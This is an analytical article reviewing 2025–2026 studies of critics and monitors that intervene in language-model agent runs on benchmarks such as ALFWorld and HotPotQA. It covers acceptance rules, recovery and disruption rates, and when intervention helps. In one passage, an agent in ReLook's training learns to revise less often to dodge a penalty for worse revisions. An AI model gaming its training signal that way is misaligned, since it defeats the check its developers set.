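Software can protect good work by checking a revision before accepting it. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this while training an agent to write web pages. The software displayed each page in a browser, and a critic that can read images scored three screenshots and suggested changes. The agent then rewrote the page, but the new page sometimes scored lower than the old one, even when the suggestions were good.

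ReLook accepts a revision only if it scores higher than every earlier version. Otherwise the agent tries again, up to ten times. If every attempt fails, the software keeps the best earlier version and stops revising. Adding this rule to training raised the agent's average score on 300 web tasks from 25.84 to 27.88 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these final scores and a different model served as the critic, so the gain isn't just a result of the critic scoring its own advice highly. But the experiment compared trained agents and doesn't show how much the rule would improve a single run.

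The rule helps whether a revision is worse because of confusion or regression to the mean. Without such a check, repeated revision can steadily lower quality. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model repeatedly rewrote its answers, and the ninth version was better than the sixth only 40% of the time. Answers kept improving when a judge accepted only the revisions it preferred. Cheng and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round of refinement, whereas a majority vote among its independent solutions became more accurate as the number of solutions grew.

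Still, the rule guarantees only a higher score from the critic. Suppose ten revisions are all as good as the original page, and the critic's scores differ only by chance. The chance that at least one revision outscores the original is then 10 in 11. Accepting it does no harm in that case, but the same random variation could lead the rule to accept a revision that is slightly worse. ReLook doesn't score the top revision again or require it to beat the original by a clear margin, either of which would reduce this risk.

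A critic that compares the two versions side by side can make a different error, favouring whichever comes first. When Reitich had a model choose among four answers, the model picked the original 79% of the time if the original came first, but only 28% of the time after the software shuffled the answers. It still favoured the first answer after the shuffling.

ProCeedRL could use ReLook's rule by scoring each refined action and going back to the original unless the refined one scores higher. This would take one more critic call for each redone step. If the agent redoes a fifth of its steps in ALFWorld, a critic-guided run would use an estimated 3.0 times as much compute as an ordinary run, up from about 2.7 times. Going back to the original action requires a rewind, so the rule wouldn't work for actions with lasting effects.

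Before adopting the acceptance rule, Li and colleagues trained the agent with a penalty for any revision that scored lower than the previous version. They dropped the penalty because the agent learned to avoid it by revising less often. With the acceptance rule, the agent revised more as training went on and settled at about two rounds per task.

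## Why can an accurate critic lower an agent's success rate?

Spoiling one good action may not matter if the agent can still finish the task, but it is more serious when the critic's interruption causes a run to fail that would have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues looked for such losses in *The Intervention Paradox*. Their critic ranked steps well (AUROC 0.94), but one of their three agents lost about 26 percentage points on a question-answering test when using it.

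### The experiment

The critic is a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA and GAIA. Each step's label was the outcome of its run. The agents were Qwen-3-8B and two much larger models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They worked on 100 HotPotQA questions, 30 GAIA questions and 202 household tasks from ALFWorld, which the critic had not seen in training.

When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.6, the software either rewound the last action or appended a one-line warning. Agents had 15 steps per run, and the critic could intervene up to three times. Vasudev and colleagues tested both responses with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones. Calibration mostly pulled the probabilities toward 0.5, so fewer exceeded the threshold.

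The table gives average success rates over repeated runs, usually three.

| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Rewind | Rewind, calibrated | Warning | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
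| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 12.2% | 14.4% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.0% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 16.5% |

No version of the critic improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA, but only some of the losses are clear. By the paper's estimate, the experiment could reliably detect changes of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. MiniMax's losses on HotPotQA and GAIA are far above those thresholds. Qwen's losses with warnings on HotPotQA are slightly above the threshold, and all of GLM's results are compatible with no effect.

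The largest gain was Qwen's 2.8-point rise on ALFWorld, which is five or six more tasks out of 202. Its p-value is 0.014 before correcting for the number of interventions tested. With four interventions, the correction Vasudev and colleagues adopted would require a p-value below 0.0125 for the best one, so the gain is suggestive at most.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with the same formula that Reitich uses for revised answers, applied to whole runs. Here p is the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic, not the share it gets right. The recovery rate r is the share of those failed tasks that succeed with the critic, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful tasks that fail with it. Recoveries then add p·r to the success rate, and disruptions subtract (1 − p)·d:

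change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The change is positive when p·r > d − p·d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p(r + d) > d, so the critic helps only if

p > d/(r + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) used a similar decomposition for self-correction.

In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time without the critic. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was

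0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 0.82

The agent's failure rate was above this, and the expected gain was

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 points. The critic disrupted more than half of the successes, but there were so few of them that a modest recovery rate outweighed the loss. With the same rates, an agent that failed only 40% of its tasks would lose about 29 points.

### How accuracy enters the formula

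Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the agent's response to intervention matters more than the critic's accuracy. But accuracy affects both r and d, as a version of the formula in *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a study of self-correction in small models, makes explicit. Let H be the share of failing runs in which the critic intervenes, and F the share of successful runs in which it does. If intervention repairs a share r* of the former and spoils a share d* of the latter, then

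change in success = p·H·r* − (1 − p)·F·d*

If a critic never interrupts a run that would have succeeded, F is zero and the critic can't lower the success rate. A good critic that sometimes interrupts such runs can lower it if it loses more runs than it saves, just as false alarms on single actions can outweigh the repairs.

A low false-alarm rate per step can also produce a high rate per run, because the critic judges every step. If it wrongly flags 5% of the steps in successful runs, and these errors are independent, it will interrupt 54% of successful 15-step runs at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

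In one pass through the 100 HotPotQA questions with Qwen, this critic intervened at least three times on 78, although the agent got only 42 wrong without it. So the critic intervened at least three times on at least 36 of the 58 questions that the agent could answer alone. It may have ranked steps well, but its threshold did not separate failing runs from successful ones.

The AUROC may also overstate how well the critic judges individual steps. It comes from 1,372 steps in runs on only 21 tasks, and every step in a run has the same label. A critic could therefore score well by recognising hard questions, without being able to predict whether redoing a step would help. When Vasudev and colleagues used the critic to choose between a successful and a failed run on the same task, it chose correctly in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. These samples are tiny, but they give no sign that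 the critic can reliably make this distinction.

### Interrupting a correct answer

Many of the disruptions began when the agent already had the right answer. One HotPotQA question asks for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can also mean "ghost man". Without the critic, Qwen answered "gweilo" immediately. With it, three interventions led the agent to reconsider this answer, and it eventually returned Chinese characters instead of the required English spelling.

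Intervention can help for the same reason. Working alone on a different question, which was about a television host, Qwen guessed *Saturday Night Live*. The critic's objections led it to search, and it found the right programme, *The Late Late Show*. In both cases, the critic pushed the agent to keep working without telling it what was wrong, which helps when the agent has guessed badly but can do harm when its answer was already right.

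Vasudev and colleagues report that in every disrupted run they examined, the agent had succeeded without the critic by step 0 or 1, counting from zero. They therefore recommend not intervening before step 2. Another of their results makes early intervention a less certain explanation for the harm. When the critic could intervene only after step 5, too late to disrupt those quick successes, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 53.0%, still 4 points below its rate without a critic. Either some harm occurs later or the 4-point loss is due to chance, in which case other losses of that size could be too.

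On ALFWorld, delaying the critic's interventions until after step 5 of 15 removed their benefit. Qwen succeeded on 4.3% of tasks with late rewinds and 5.8% with late warnings, compared with 5.8% without a critic. Household tasks take many steps, so late interventions may leave the agent too few steps to act on them.

### Chains of interventions

An intervention can lead to further interventions. A Qwen agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, and it had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic objected at once, the agent began a search, and the critic objected to that too. The agent ran out of steps without submitting an answer.

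This was common with MiniMax, whose share of HotPotQA runs ending without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. That increase is larger than the fall in its success rate, so missing answers could account for all of the fall. The critic could intervene only three times per run, so much of the wasted time probably came from the agent's own further searching. Vasudev and colleagues did not test a simple safeguard, such as making the agent submit its best answer before the last step.

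The paper attributes part of the difference between agents to calibration, which reduced the average number of interventions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax. However, GLM was just as successful with 2.50 interventions per task as with no critic, so its robustness must come mostly from how it responds to intervention. It may return to its original answer more readily than MiniMax does, but the paper doesn't test this.

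### Other thresholds, triggers and messages

Changing the threshold did not bring Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA back to the 57% it reached without a critic. With calibrated rewinds and thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, the rate ranged from 43% to 54% and varied irregularly as the threshold rose. Small differences between thresholds mean little, because the same setting, a threshold of 0.6, had a success rate of 51% in this sweep and 54.7% in the main results.

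Random interventions were about as harmful as the critic's. Qwen's success rate was 48.3% when the software intervened at a random 20% of steps, 41.7% at 50%, and 49.0% when it intervened at random as often as the critic did. When the critic chose the steps, the success rate was 51.0% in this comparison, which suggests that its choices added little. If the 54.7% from the main results is more accurate, its choices helped more, but still not enough to make up for the harm.

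The warning's effect depended on the agent. Intervening without any text raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 52.0% when the action stayed in place, but slightly lowered it with rewinds. GLM seemed to do better with the warning, succeeding 71.0% of the time against 68.7% without it. But in the main results, GLM's success rate with the same warning was 66.7%, which would mean it did better without the warning.

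Vasudev and colleagues also replaced the warning with what they describe as a short explanation, written by the agent's own model, that takes account of the context. This raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. However, the template printed for this test is generic, with the predicted chance of failure and an instruction to stop, think more carefully and try a different approach. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about critiques that identify the mistake.

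A larger critic did not predict failure better. A 14B model trained with the same settings had an AUROC of 0.905, and the best of four 14B versions reached 0.927. Vasudev and colleagues suggest that the training data were too narrow for a larger model to help. They never used the 14B critics to intervene, so the experiment does not show how a larger critic would affect the agent's success rate.

### A perfect critic and a second run

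Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what a perfect critic could achieve on HotPotQA by counting only interventions in runs that fail without one, which keeps every recovery without any disruptions. They compared this estimate with the result of running the agent twice and always choosing the better run.

| Agent | No critic | Perfect intervention | Perfect choice between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
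| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

The paper's text gives a gain of 11 to 17 points for choosing between two runs, but its table shows 6.7 to 11.0. Choosing still has a higher ceiling than intervention for every agent. Neither ceiling is attainable in practice, since no critic predicts every failure and no judge always recognises the better run. The low ceiling for intervention applies only to rewinds with a generic message. Perfect prediction adds p·r to the success rate, so feedback that recovered 40% of Qwen's failures instead of 18% would raise the ceiling from 7.7 points to about 17.

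The same figures help with a problem in the recovery and disruption rates, which include changes that would happen without any critic. Agents behave partly at random, so a second run can fail where the first succeeded. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, five identical runs of one agent gave mixed results at 16 of 32 test points. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42% of the agent configurations it tested finished their task in some runs but not others.

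Suppose every task has the same chance of failure, p, and repeated runs are independent. A second run without a critic then succeeds on a share 1 − p of the tasks that failed the first time and fails on a share p of those that succeeded. The break-even failure rate is

p/((1 − p) + p) = p

so it equals the agent's actual failure rate, and the expected change is zero. This remains true on average when some tasks are harder than others, because a failure followed by a success is as likely as the reverse. But r and d themselves can be large even though nothing has intervened.

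If all tasks in the ALFWorld pilot were equally hard, an independent second run without the critic would have a recovery rate of 11% and a disruption rate of 89%. The measured rates with the critic were 12% and 56%. Tasks vary in difficulty, so the actual rates for a second run would be lower than 11% and 89%. Without measuring them, we can't tell how much of the 56% the critic caused. A rerun control would measure them by running the agent again without intervention, so that the recoveries and disruptions that occur anyway can be subtracted.

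Vasudev and colleagues don't report such a control, but a rough one follows from their ceilings. The gain from perfect choice between two runs is the share of tasks that fail in one run and succeed in the other, counted in one direction. Dividing it by the failure rate gives the recovery rate of a plain rerun, and dividing it by the success rate gives the disruption rate. The gain from perfect intervention gives the critic's recovery rate in the same way, and the measured change in success then gives its disruption rate. These are the results for calibrated rewinds on HotPotQA:

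| Agent | Recovery with critic | Recovery by rerun | Disruption with critic | Disruption by rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 18% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 23% | 9% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 11% | 31% | 47% | 17% |

By this estimate, the critic disrupted Qwen and GLM no more than a second run would have, but it recovered fewer failures than a rerun would have. With MiniMax, the critic did real harm by nearly tripling the disruption rate. The estimate for Qwen is shaky because a smaller analysis in the same paper puts the gain from perfect choice at 5.3 points instead of 11.0. The lower figure would roughly halve Qwen's rerun rates, which would mean that the critic caused some of Qwen's disruption.

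A test outside the agent setting also fits this account. Vasudev and colleagues had Qwen write software fixes in a single attempt, with no tools or further steps. It succeeded on 10.0% of 30 tasks without a critic, 7.8% with rewinds and 10.0% with warnings. If attempts are independent, the recovery rate should be about 10%, and disruptions should cancel the recoveries, so the expected change is zero. They also argue that intervention can't help here, but they put the recovery rate for independent attempts close to zero.

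In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li and colleagues collected much more data on interruptions of good runs. They inserted a message after every step but the last of 1,864 runs, then let the agent continue to the end. The four kinds of message ranged from self-reflection to an action written by a stronger model. On AppWorld, intervening at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score with every kind of message, including the stronger model's action. The prompted agents lost up to 0.14 with Gemma-4-31B and 0.32 with Qwen3.6-35B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

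Those figures also include random variation, which can only lower the score of a run that has already succeeded. Li and colleagues account for this in a separate comparison that subtracts the change caused by rerunning the agent from the same step without intervening. Their method for choosing when to intervene was the best in 11 of 12 settings before the subtraction and 10 after it, so reruns alone don't explain its advantage. They also found that intervening once in every AppWorld run helped Gemma but lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points.

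### Whether the formula predicts anything

The formula only counts gains and losses, so it always matches the runs its rates come from. Reitich calls it an accounting identity rather than an empirical model. The pilot's rates give a gain of 4.5 points, close to the measured 4.7, but this match doesn't test the formula. A test would have to apply the rates to new tasks.

On all 202 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen's failure rate was 94.2%, so the pilot's rates predict a gain of 8.1 points. The measured gain from rewinds was only 2.1 points with raw probabilities and 1.1 with calibrated ones. One likely reason for the gap is that Qwen solved only five or six of the 50 pilot tasks in each run, so the disruption rate was estimated from very few successes.

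Using rates from a mixture of benchmarks can even give the wrong direction. For HotPotQA and GAIA together, Vasudev and colleagues report a recovery rate of 0.17 and a disruption rate of 0.22 for Qwen, which puts the break-even failure rate at 56%. Qwen fails 81% of GAIA questions, so the formula predicts a gain:

0.81 × 0.17 − 0.19 × 0.22 ≈ +0.096

Qwen was predicted to gain 9.6 points, but it lost between 4.4 and 10.0 in the four versions of the experiment. The 30 GAIA questions are too few to establish the size of the loss, but the prediction was poor.

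The pooled counts also conflict with the main results. They show net gains for Qwen (66 recoveries and 31 disruptions) and GLM (58 and 13), but neither agent's average rose on either benchmark, so the counts can't describe the same runs. The paper states that MiniMax had 7.3 disruptions for every recovery, but its table lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries. Dividing the disruption rate (0.35) by the recovery rate (0.12) gives only about 2.9. The HotPotQA results alone imply a ratio of about 7.5, so the stated figure may come from them.

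Reitich's tests on arithmetic problems show when such rates carry over to new problems. In the tests, one model received another model's worked solutions to problems at five levels of difficulty. When new problems had the same mix of levels, the pooled rates predicted accuracy to within about 0.8 points on average. When all the new problems came from one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

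Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using a critic, and caution that the pilot's estimates may not carry over to other kinds of task. The pilot should also match the difficulty of the later tasks and include a rerun without intervention. Severe damage from a critic, as with MiniMax, would be easiest to detect. A gain or loss of a few points is hard to measure on 50 tasks, since even a full benchmark gives noisy results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), single runs of the same coding agents on 500 tasks differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

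### Why the same model gained 22 points elsewhere

In ProCeedRL, Qwen3-8B gained 22 points on ALFWorld when it served as its own critic, without extra training. In the experiment by Vasudev and colleagues, it gained at most 2.8 points. The two set-ups have little in common besides the agent's model and the household simulation.

| | Gao and colleagues | Vasudev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success without a critic | 47.1% | 5.8% |
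| Best success with a critic | 69.2% | 8.6% |
| Step limit | 50 | 15 |
| Interventions allowed per run | No fixed limit | 3 |
| Critic | Qwen3-8B, prompted for the task | Qwen3-0.6B, trained on other tasks |
| Feedback | Score and written critique, sometimes with a better action | Generic warning |
| Information about the action's result | Critic can describe it | Warning can't describe it |

The difference in starting success rates can't explain the gap through the formula alone, because a higher failure rate leaves more failures to recover and should favour intervention. To gain 22 points from 47.1%, ProCeedRL must have recovered at least 42% of the failing runs, and more if its critic disrupted any successful ones. For the gain of 2.8 points from 5.8%, the recovery rate can't have been above about 9%, even if the critic disrupted every success. ProCeedRL therefore recovered failures at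 least four times as often.

The step limit may be a large part of the reason, because a run that needs 25 steps cannot succeed in 15, however good the critique is. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026), a trained agent solved 97.8% of the 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, but its successful runs averaged 14.7 steps, and tasks with two objects averaged 21.8. *GraphACM* (2026) reports averages of 22 to 33 steps for three recent models, including failed runs. The limit of 15 would have cut off many of these runs.

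The low scores of the stronger agents also suggest that the step limit matters. GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 are much more capable than Qwen3-8B, yet they solved only about 15% of the tasks with a 15-step limit, compared with Qwen's 47% in the other set-up. Something besides ability must have held them back, although it could be the prompts or the software rather than the step limit. An efficient agent can often finish within 15 steps, though. In *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026), a 1.5B model trained on ALFWorld averaged only 8.65 steps when it succeeded.

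The content of the feedback could matter as much. ProCeedRL's critic can recommend a specific action, while the other critic can only warn of failure. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that specific messages worked better than generic ones for invented details in tool calls, but invented details are a much narrower kind of mistake.

ProCeedRL also benefits from seeing the next observation, as in the example of the empty drawer. A rewind with a generic warning deletes what the agent saw, so the agent may open the same drawer again. Appending the warning instead keeps the observation in the context. This method produced the best ALFWorld result for Qwen, but it beat the rewind by only 0.7 points.

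Neither paper varies these features one at a time on ALFWorld, so their separate effects are unknown. ProCeedRL's critic also does far more reasoning than a small classifier, which could explain some of the difference. The step limit would be the easiest to test, by running the generic warning with 50 steps and ProCeedRL with 15. *RIPPLE* (2026) describes a suitable design for testing feedback content, using coding agents. It restarts the agent from the same point with the same random seed and number of turns left, and changes only the critique, which can be complete, generic, wrong or absent.

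## When and where should a critic step in?

A critic that lowers an agent's average success rate may still help at some steps. An ordinary run can't show which ones, because it continues from each step either with an intervention or without one. Several groups in 2026 therefore restarted runs from a given step and continued them both with and without an intervention.

### Feedback at every step

The most direct measurement comes from *From Uncertainty to Action*, in which Li and colleagues added messages after every step but the last of 1,864 runs. The runs came from two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. The team tested reflection, critic feedback, actions written by a stronger model, and memory-based guidance. In memory-based guidance, the agent's own model reads the run and a note about mistakes the agent has made on other tasks, then sends a diagnosis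 and the next actions to take.

The outcomes of about 82,000 continuations make up what Li and colleagues call the stepwise outcome table. If S is the final score of a run, from 0 to 1, the entry for message m after step t is

Δₘ(t) = S(run with message m after step t) − S(original run)

This directly measures the gain from intervening, which most critics' scores only approximate. Messages at random steps made successful AppWorld runs worse, so a critic has to recognise failing runs and find a step in them where its feedback would help.

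### Failing runs and helpful steps

Li and colleagues tested 14 measures of uncertainty, most of them calculated from the probabilities that the agent's model gave to its own words. Together, the measures separated failing AppWorld runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But the measures best at detecting failing runs were not the best at finding helpful steps within them. The correlation between the measures' rankings on the two tasks was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen.

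P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to its own step being correct. It was among the weakest measures for detecting failing runs with Gemma, and with Qwen it did slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.44). It was the most consistent measure for ranking helpful steps above unhelpful ones, but its ranking of the steps in a failed run had a median correlation of only 0.15 with the measured gains from memory-based guidance.

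The step at which intervening helps also depends on the kind of feedback. Results for the four kinds were moderately correlated on which failed runs could be saved (0.17 to 0.66), but barely correlated on where to intervene in those runs (0.02 to 0.19). A critic that learns where one kind of feedback helps would probably have to learn again for another.

### The step with the mistake

In this experiment, waiting for the first mistake usually meant intervening too late. In failed runs that a message could still save, messages helped most in the middle of the run, but the first step judged incorrect came in the last third. Feedback also helped less after a step judged incorrect than after one judged correct.

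One possible reason is that a message in the middle of a run can prevent a mistake. After a mistake, the agent has fewer steps left and may have to undo some damage first. Inaccurate labels may also contribute, since Rahman and colleagues found that even strong models often misidentify where the first mistake occurs in a long run.

Li and colleagues tested only appended feedback, so their result doesn't settle whether to rewind a poor step. Rewinding might help most at the steps where appended feedback helps least. Testing this would require a similar table for runs in which the agent retakes each step.

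### Predicting the gain

Li and colleagues used their table to train a monitor called Value of Steering, or VoS. From the 14 uncertainty measures and the step number, it predicts how much memory-based guidance would change the final score:

V(t) = expected Δ(t), given the measures

VoS can work on a finished run or a live one. With a finished run, it compares all the steps and resumes from the one with the highest predicted gain, if that gain reaches a threshold. In a live run, it can use only the steps so far, and it intervenes at the first step, from the third onward, whose predicted gain reaches the threshold.

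The threshold depends on a harm budget, which is the share of successful runs that the monitor may interrupt. For each successful training run, the software finds the highest gain that the monitor predicts at any step. If there are 50 such runs and the budget is 10%, the software sets the threshold so that only the five highest of these maxima reach it. Using each run's maximum controls the false-alarm rate per run, which can be high even when the rate per step is low. VoS picks a budget between 5% and 30% based on its results on the training runs. New runs can differ from these, so the share of successful runs interrupted may exceed the budget.

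VoS raised the average score in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and mode, by 7.8 points on average. The table gives the usual measure for each benchmark, which is tasks completed for AppWorld and ALFWorld and average score for WebShop.

| Benchmark and agent | No intervention | VoS, finished runs | VoS, live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
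| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

Almost half of the total gain comes from Qwen's two results on ALFWorld, and the average gain across the other ten settings is 4.9 points. Choosing carefully when to intervene also mattered less for Qwen on ALFWorld than elsewhere, at least in live runs. Intervening once in every run, at a step chosen from the training runs, raised its success rate to 69.0%, close to the 71.1% with VoS. On AppWorld, the same policy lowered Qwen's success rate by 9.9 points, while VoS raised it by about 1. This roughly matches the break-even formula, since Qwen failed more often on ALFWorld and had fewer successes to lose.

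Good timing explains only part of these gains. When Li and colleagues trained the monitor to send Gemma critic feedback instead of memory-based guidance, the gain on AppWorld fell from 4.5 points to 2.2 for finished runs and from 4.6 to 0.2 for live ones. Memory-based guidance draws on a record of the agent's habits, which an ordinary critic doesn't have. Letting the monitor choose the kind of message at each step worked no better overall than always using memory-based guidance.

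Some of the improvement came from running the agent again rather than from the message. In finished ALFWorld runs, the message accounted for 5.0 points of Gemma's 10.7-point gain and 17.3 points of Qwen's 25.9-point gain. Excluding the effect of rerunning turned Qwen's 1.1-point gain in live AppWorld runs into a 0.1-point loss, but Gemma's AppWorld gains remained just over 5 points in both finished and live runs.

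### What the monitor should learn to predict

VoS learns from measured changes in score, which are expensive to collect because the agent has to finish the task again from every step. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether cheaper training targets would do. These are the results for Gemma on AppWorld, where it completed 69.0% of tasks without intervention:

| What the monitor learned to predict | Finished runs | Live runs |
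|---|---|---|
| Whether the run fails | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| Whether intervening helps, yes or no | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| Whether the step is correct | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Chance of success without intervention | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| Measured change in score | 73.4% | 73.6% |

On finished runs, a monitor trained to predict failure gained almost nothing. On live runs, the targets differed by at most 1.5 points, and VoS's own result varied by about 1.8 points across data splits, so the advantage there is uncertain.

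Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect in *Calibration Is Not Control*. At points in ALFWorld runs, their controller could let the agent continue, hand the run to an expert planner, or quit. In the training environment, they executed all three choices from the same point. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small penalties for each step and for a handover. They measured regret, the difference in value between the best choice and the controller's choice.

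The researchers changed only what the model learned to predict, keeping the inputs, type of model and method of setting thresholds the same. Regret was 0.513 when the model predicted failure and 0.094 when it predicted the value of handing over.

Two runs can be equally likely to fail but need different responses, because an expert may be able to save one but not the other. Among points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over to an expert was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. Recalibration can't separate these cases because it leaves their order unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's own confidence scores, the calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318.

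In a further live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over instead of the planner. A controller that acted on predicted failure handed over 48% of the runs and succeeded in 37%. One trained on the outcomes of intervening handed over 35% and succeeded in 45%, compared with 40% when every run was handed over. The reason for the better controller's advantage is less clear here than in the comparison on regret, because it also received more detailed information about the run.

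Handing over to a stronger agent is a much more powerful intervention than giving feedback. When Zhang and colleagues instead had the same model check its own answers, choosing the moment well reduced regret by only 0.029 on school mathematics and 0.019 on HotpotQA, and the second figure is compatible with no effect. In a small pilot on ALFWorld, letting the same model repair its own run beat continuing in at most one of eight cases. If feedback is weak, it may be worth giving at few steps.

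### When uncertainty means different things

Many systems intervene when the agent seems uncertain. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* that this rule can be backwards. Their intervention uses extra computation, in most of their tests by trying several candidate actions in copies of the environment and keeping the one that leads to the highest score. They compared the benefit of intervening with the agent's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words.

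On FEVER, a fact-checking test, higher entropy was associated with less benefit for Phi-3.5 (a correlation of −0.16) but more benefit for Llama-3.1 (+0.43). On HotpotQA, the correlation was −0.33 for Qwen3-4B and +0.18 for Phi-3.5. So the same entropy-based rule could be right for one agent and wrong for another on the same questions.

The paper's explanation is that uncertainty has two sources. In the museum example, an agent might hesitate between two good searches, and trying both would help. But an agent that has read only about Tomas Reed might be uncertain about the founder's birthplace because it lacks the facts, and comparing several guesses wouldn't supply them. Suppose benefit rises with entropy at a rate β in the first kind of situation and falls at a rate α in the second. If the second kind makes up a share s of all steps, the overall relationship is roughly

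β − (α + β)s

which becomes negative once s exceeds β/(α + β). With equal rates, that happens when more than half of the steps are of the second kind.

An experiment on HotpotQA supports only half of this account. Giving the agent the correct evidence at the start raised the correlation between entropy and benefit from −0.04 to +0.31, as the account predicts. Restricting the evidence also raised the correlation, to +0.12, although the account predicts a drop.

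The paper's own method, DIAL, learns from data when extra computation helps. During 50 practice runs, it picks steps at random and compares the agent's action with the one the extra computation selects. A simple classifier then learns how features such as entropy, the step number and the number of available actions relate to whether the second action is better. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, DIAL's success rate was 95.2% on HotpotQA and 43.8% on WebShop. Reversing the sign of every learned weight, so that the classifier favoured the wrong steps, reduced the rates to 58.2% and 20.6%.

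A critic should not be expected to match DIAL's success rates, because DIAL's extra computation chooses actions using the environment's own scoring function. On HotpotQA, that means comparing answers with the correct one. Even with this advantage, DIAL did not learn when to leave the agent alone. On Plancraft, a crafting game, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 29.8% of tasks without intervention, 22.8% with intervention at every step and 23.3% with DIAL.

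### The Causal Intervention Router

Xiao and colleagues built a controller for a much simpler intervention in their ALFWorld experiment with outdated and missing observations. The controller could trigger a refresh, which performs an extra "look" action and adds the result to the context. The researchers continued each run from the same point twice, once with a refresh and once without.

Across 106 tasks, the refresh recovered 2 runs and disrupted 6 when the agent's observation was already correct. When the observation was two actions old, the refresh recovered 17 runs and disrupted 10.

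Most of the benefit of a refresh remained even when the agent couldn't see the new information. In a test with 67 tasks, a refresh four actions after the outdated observation raised the success rate by 13.4 points. Running the same "look" action but hiding its result raised it by 10.4 points, and 8 of the 10 runs that the full refresh recovered also succeeded this way. Asking the agent to replan without looking added only 1.5 points. The experiment doesn't show why a hidden result helps. Any change to the context can change the course of a run, but replanning also changes the context and helped much less. When the observation was correct and the software intervened immediately, replanning was the most harmful of the three interventions, lowering success by 14.9 points.

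The Causal Intervention Router, or CIR, decides when to refresh. From features such as repeated actions and lack of progress, three small models estimate the chance that the agent has received a faulty observation, the chance p₀ that the run succeeds without a refresh, and the chance p₁ that it succeeds with one. CIR combines the last two into a rescue score and a harm score:

rescue = (1 − p₀) × p₁

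harm = p₀ × (1 − p₁)

The rescue score is high when the run would probably fail alone and succeed with a refresh, and the harm score is high in the opposite case. The value of intervening is then

u = rescue − λ × harm

where λ is the weight on harm. If λ is 1, u is simply p₁ − p₀. Xiao and colleagues set it to 2, so that spoiling a run counts twice as much as saving one. CIR refreshes if u is at least 0, the chance of a faulty observation is at least 0.876, and the predicted chance of failure is at least 0.052. It checks one, two and four actions after the point where the software may have altered the observation, and refreshes at most once per run.

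On 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, CIR raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33%. It changed 11 of the 300 runs from failure to success and 2 from success to failure. Most of the gain came when the agent's observation was two actions old, a condition in which success rose from 60.00% to 69.33%. CIR never intervened when the observation was correct.

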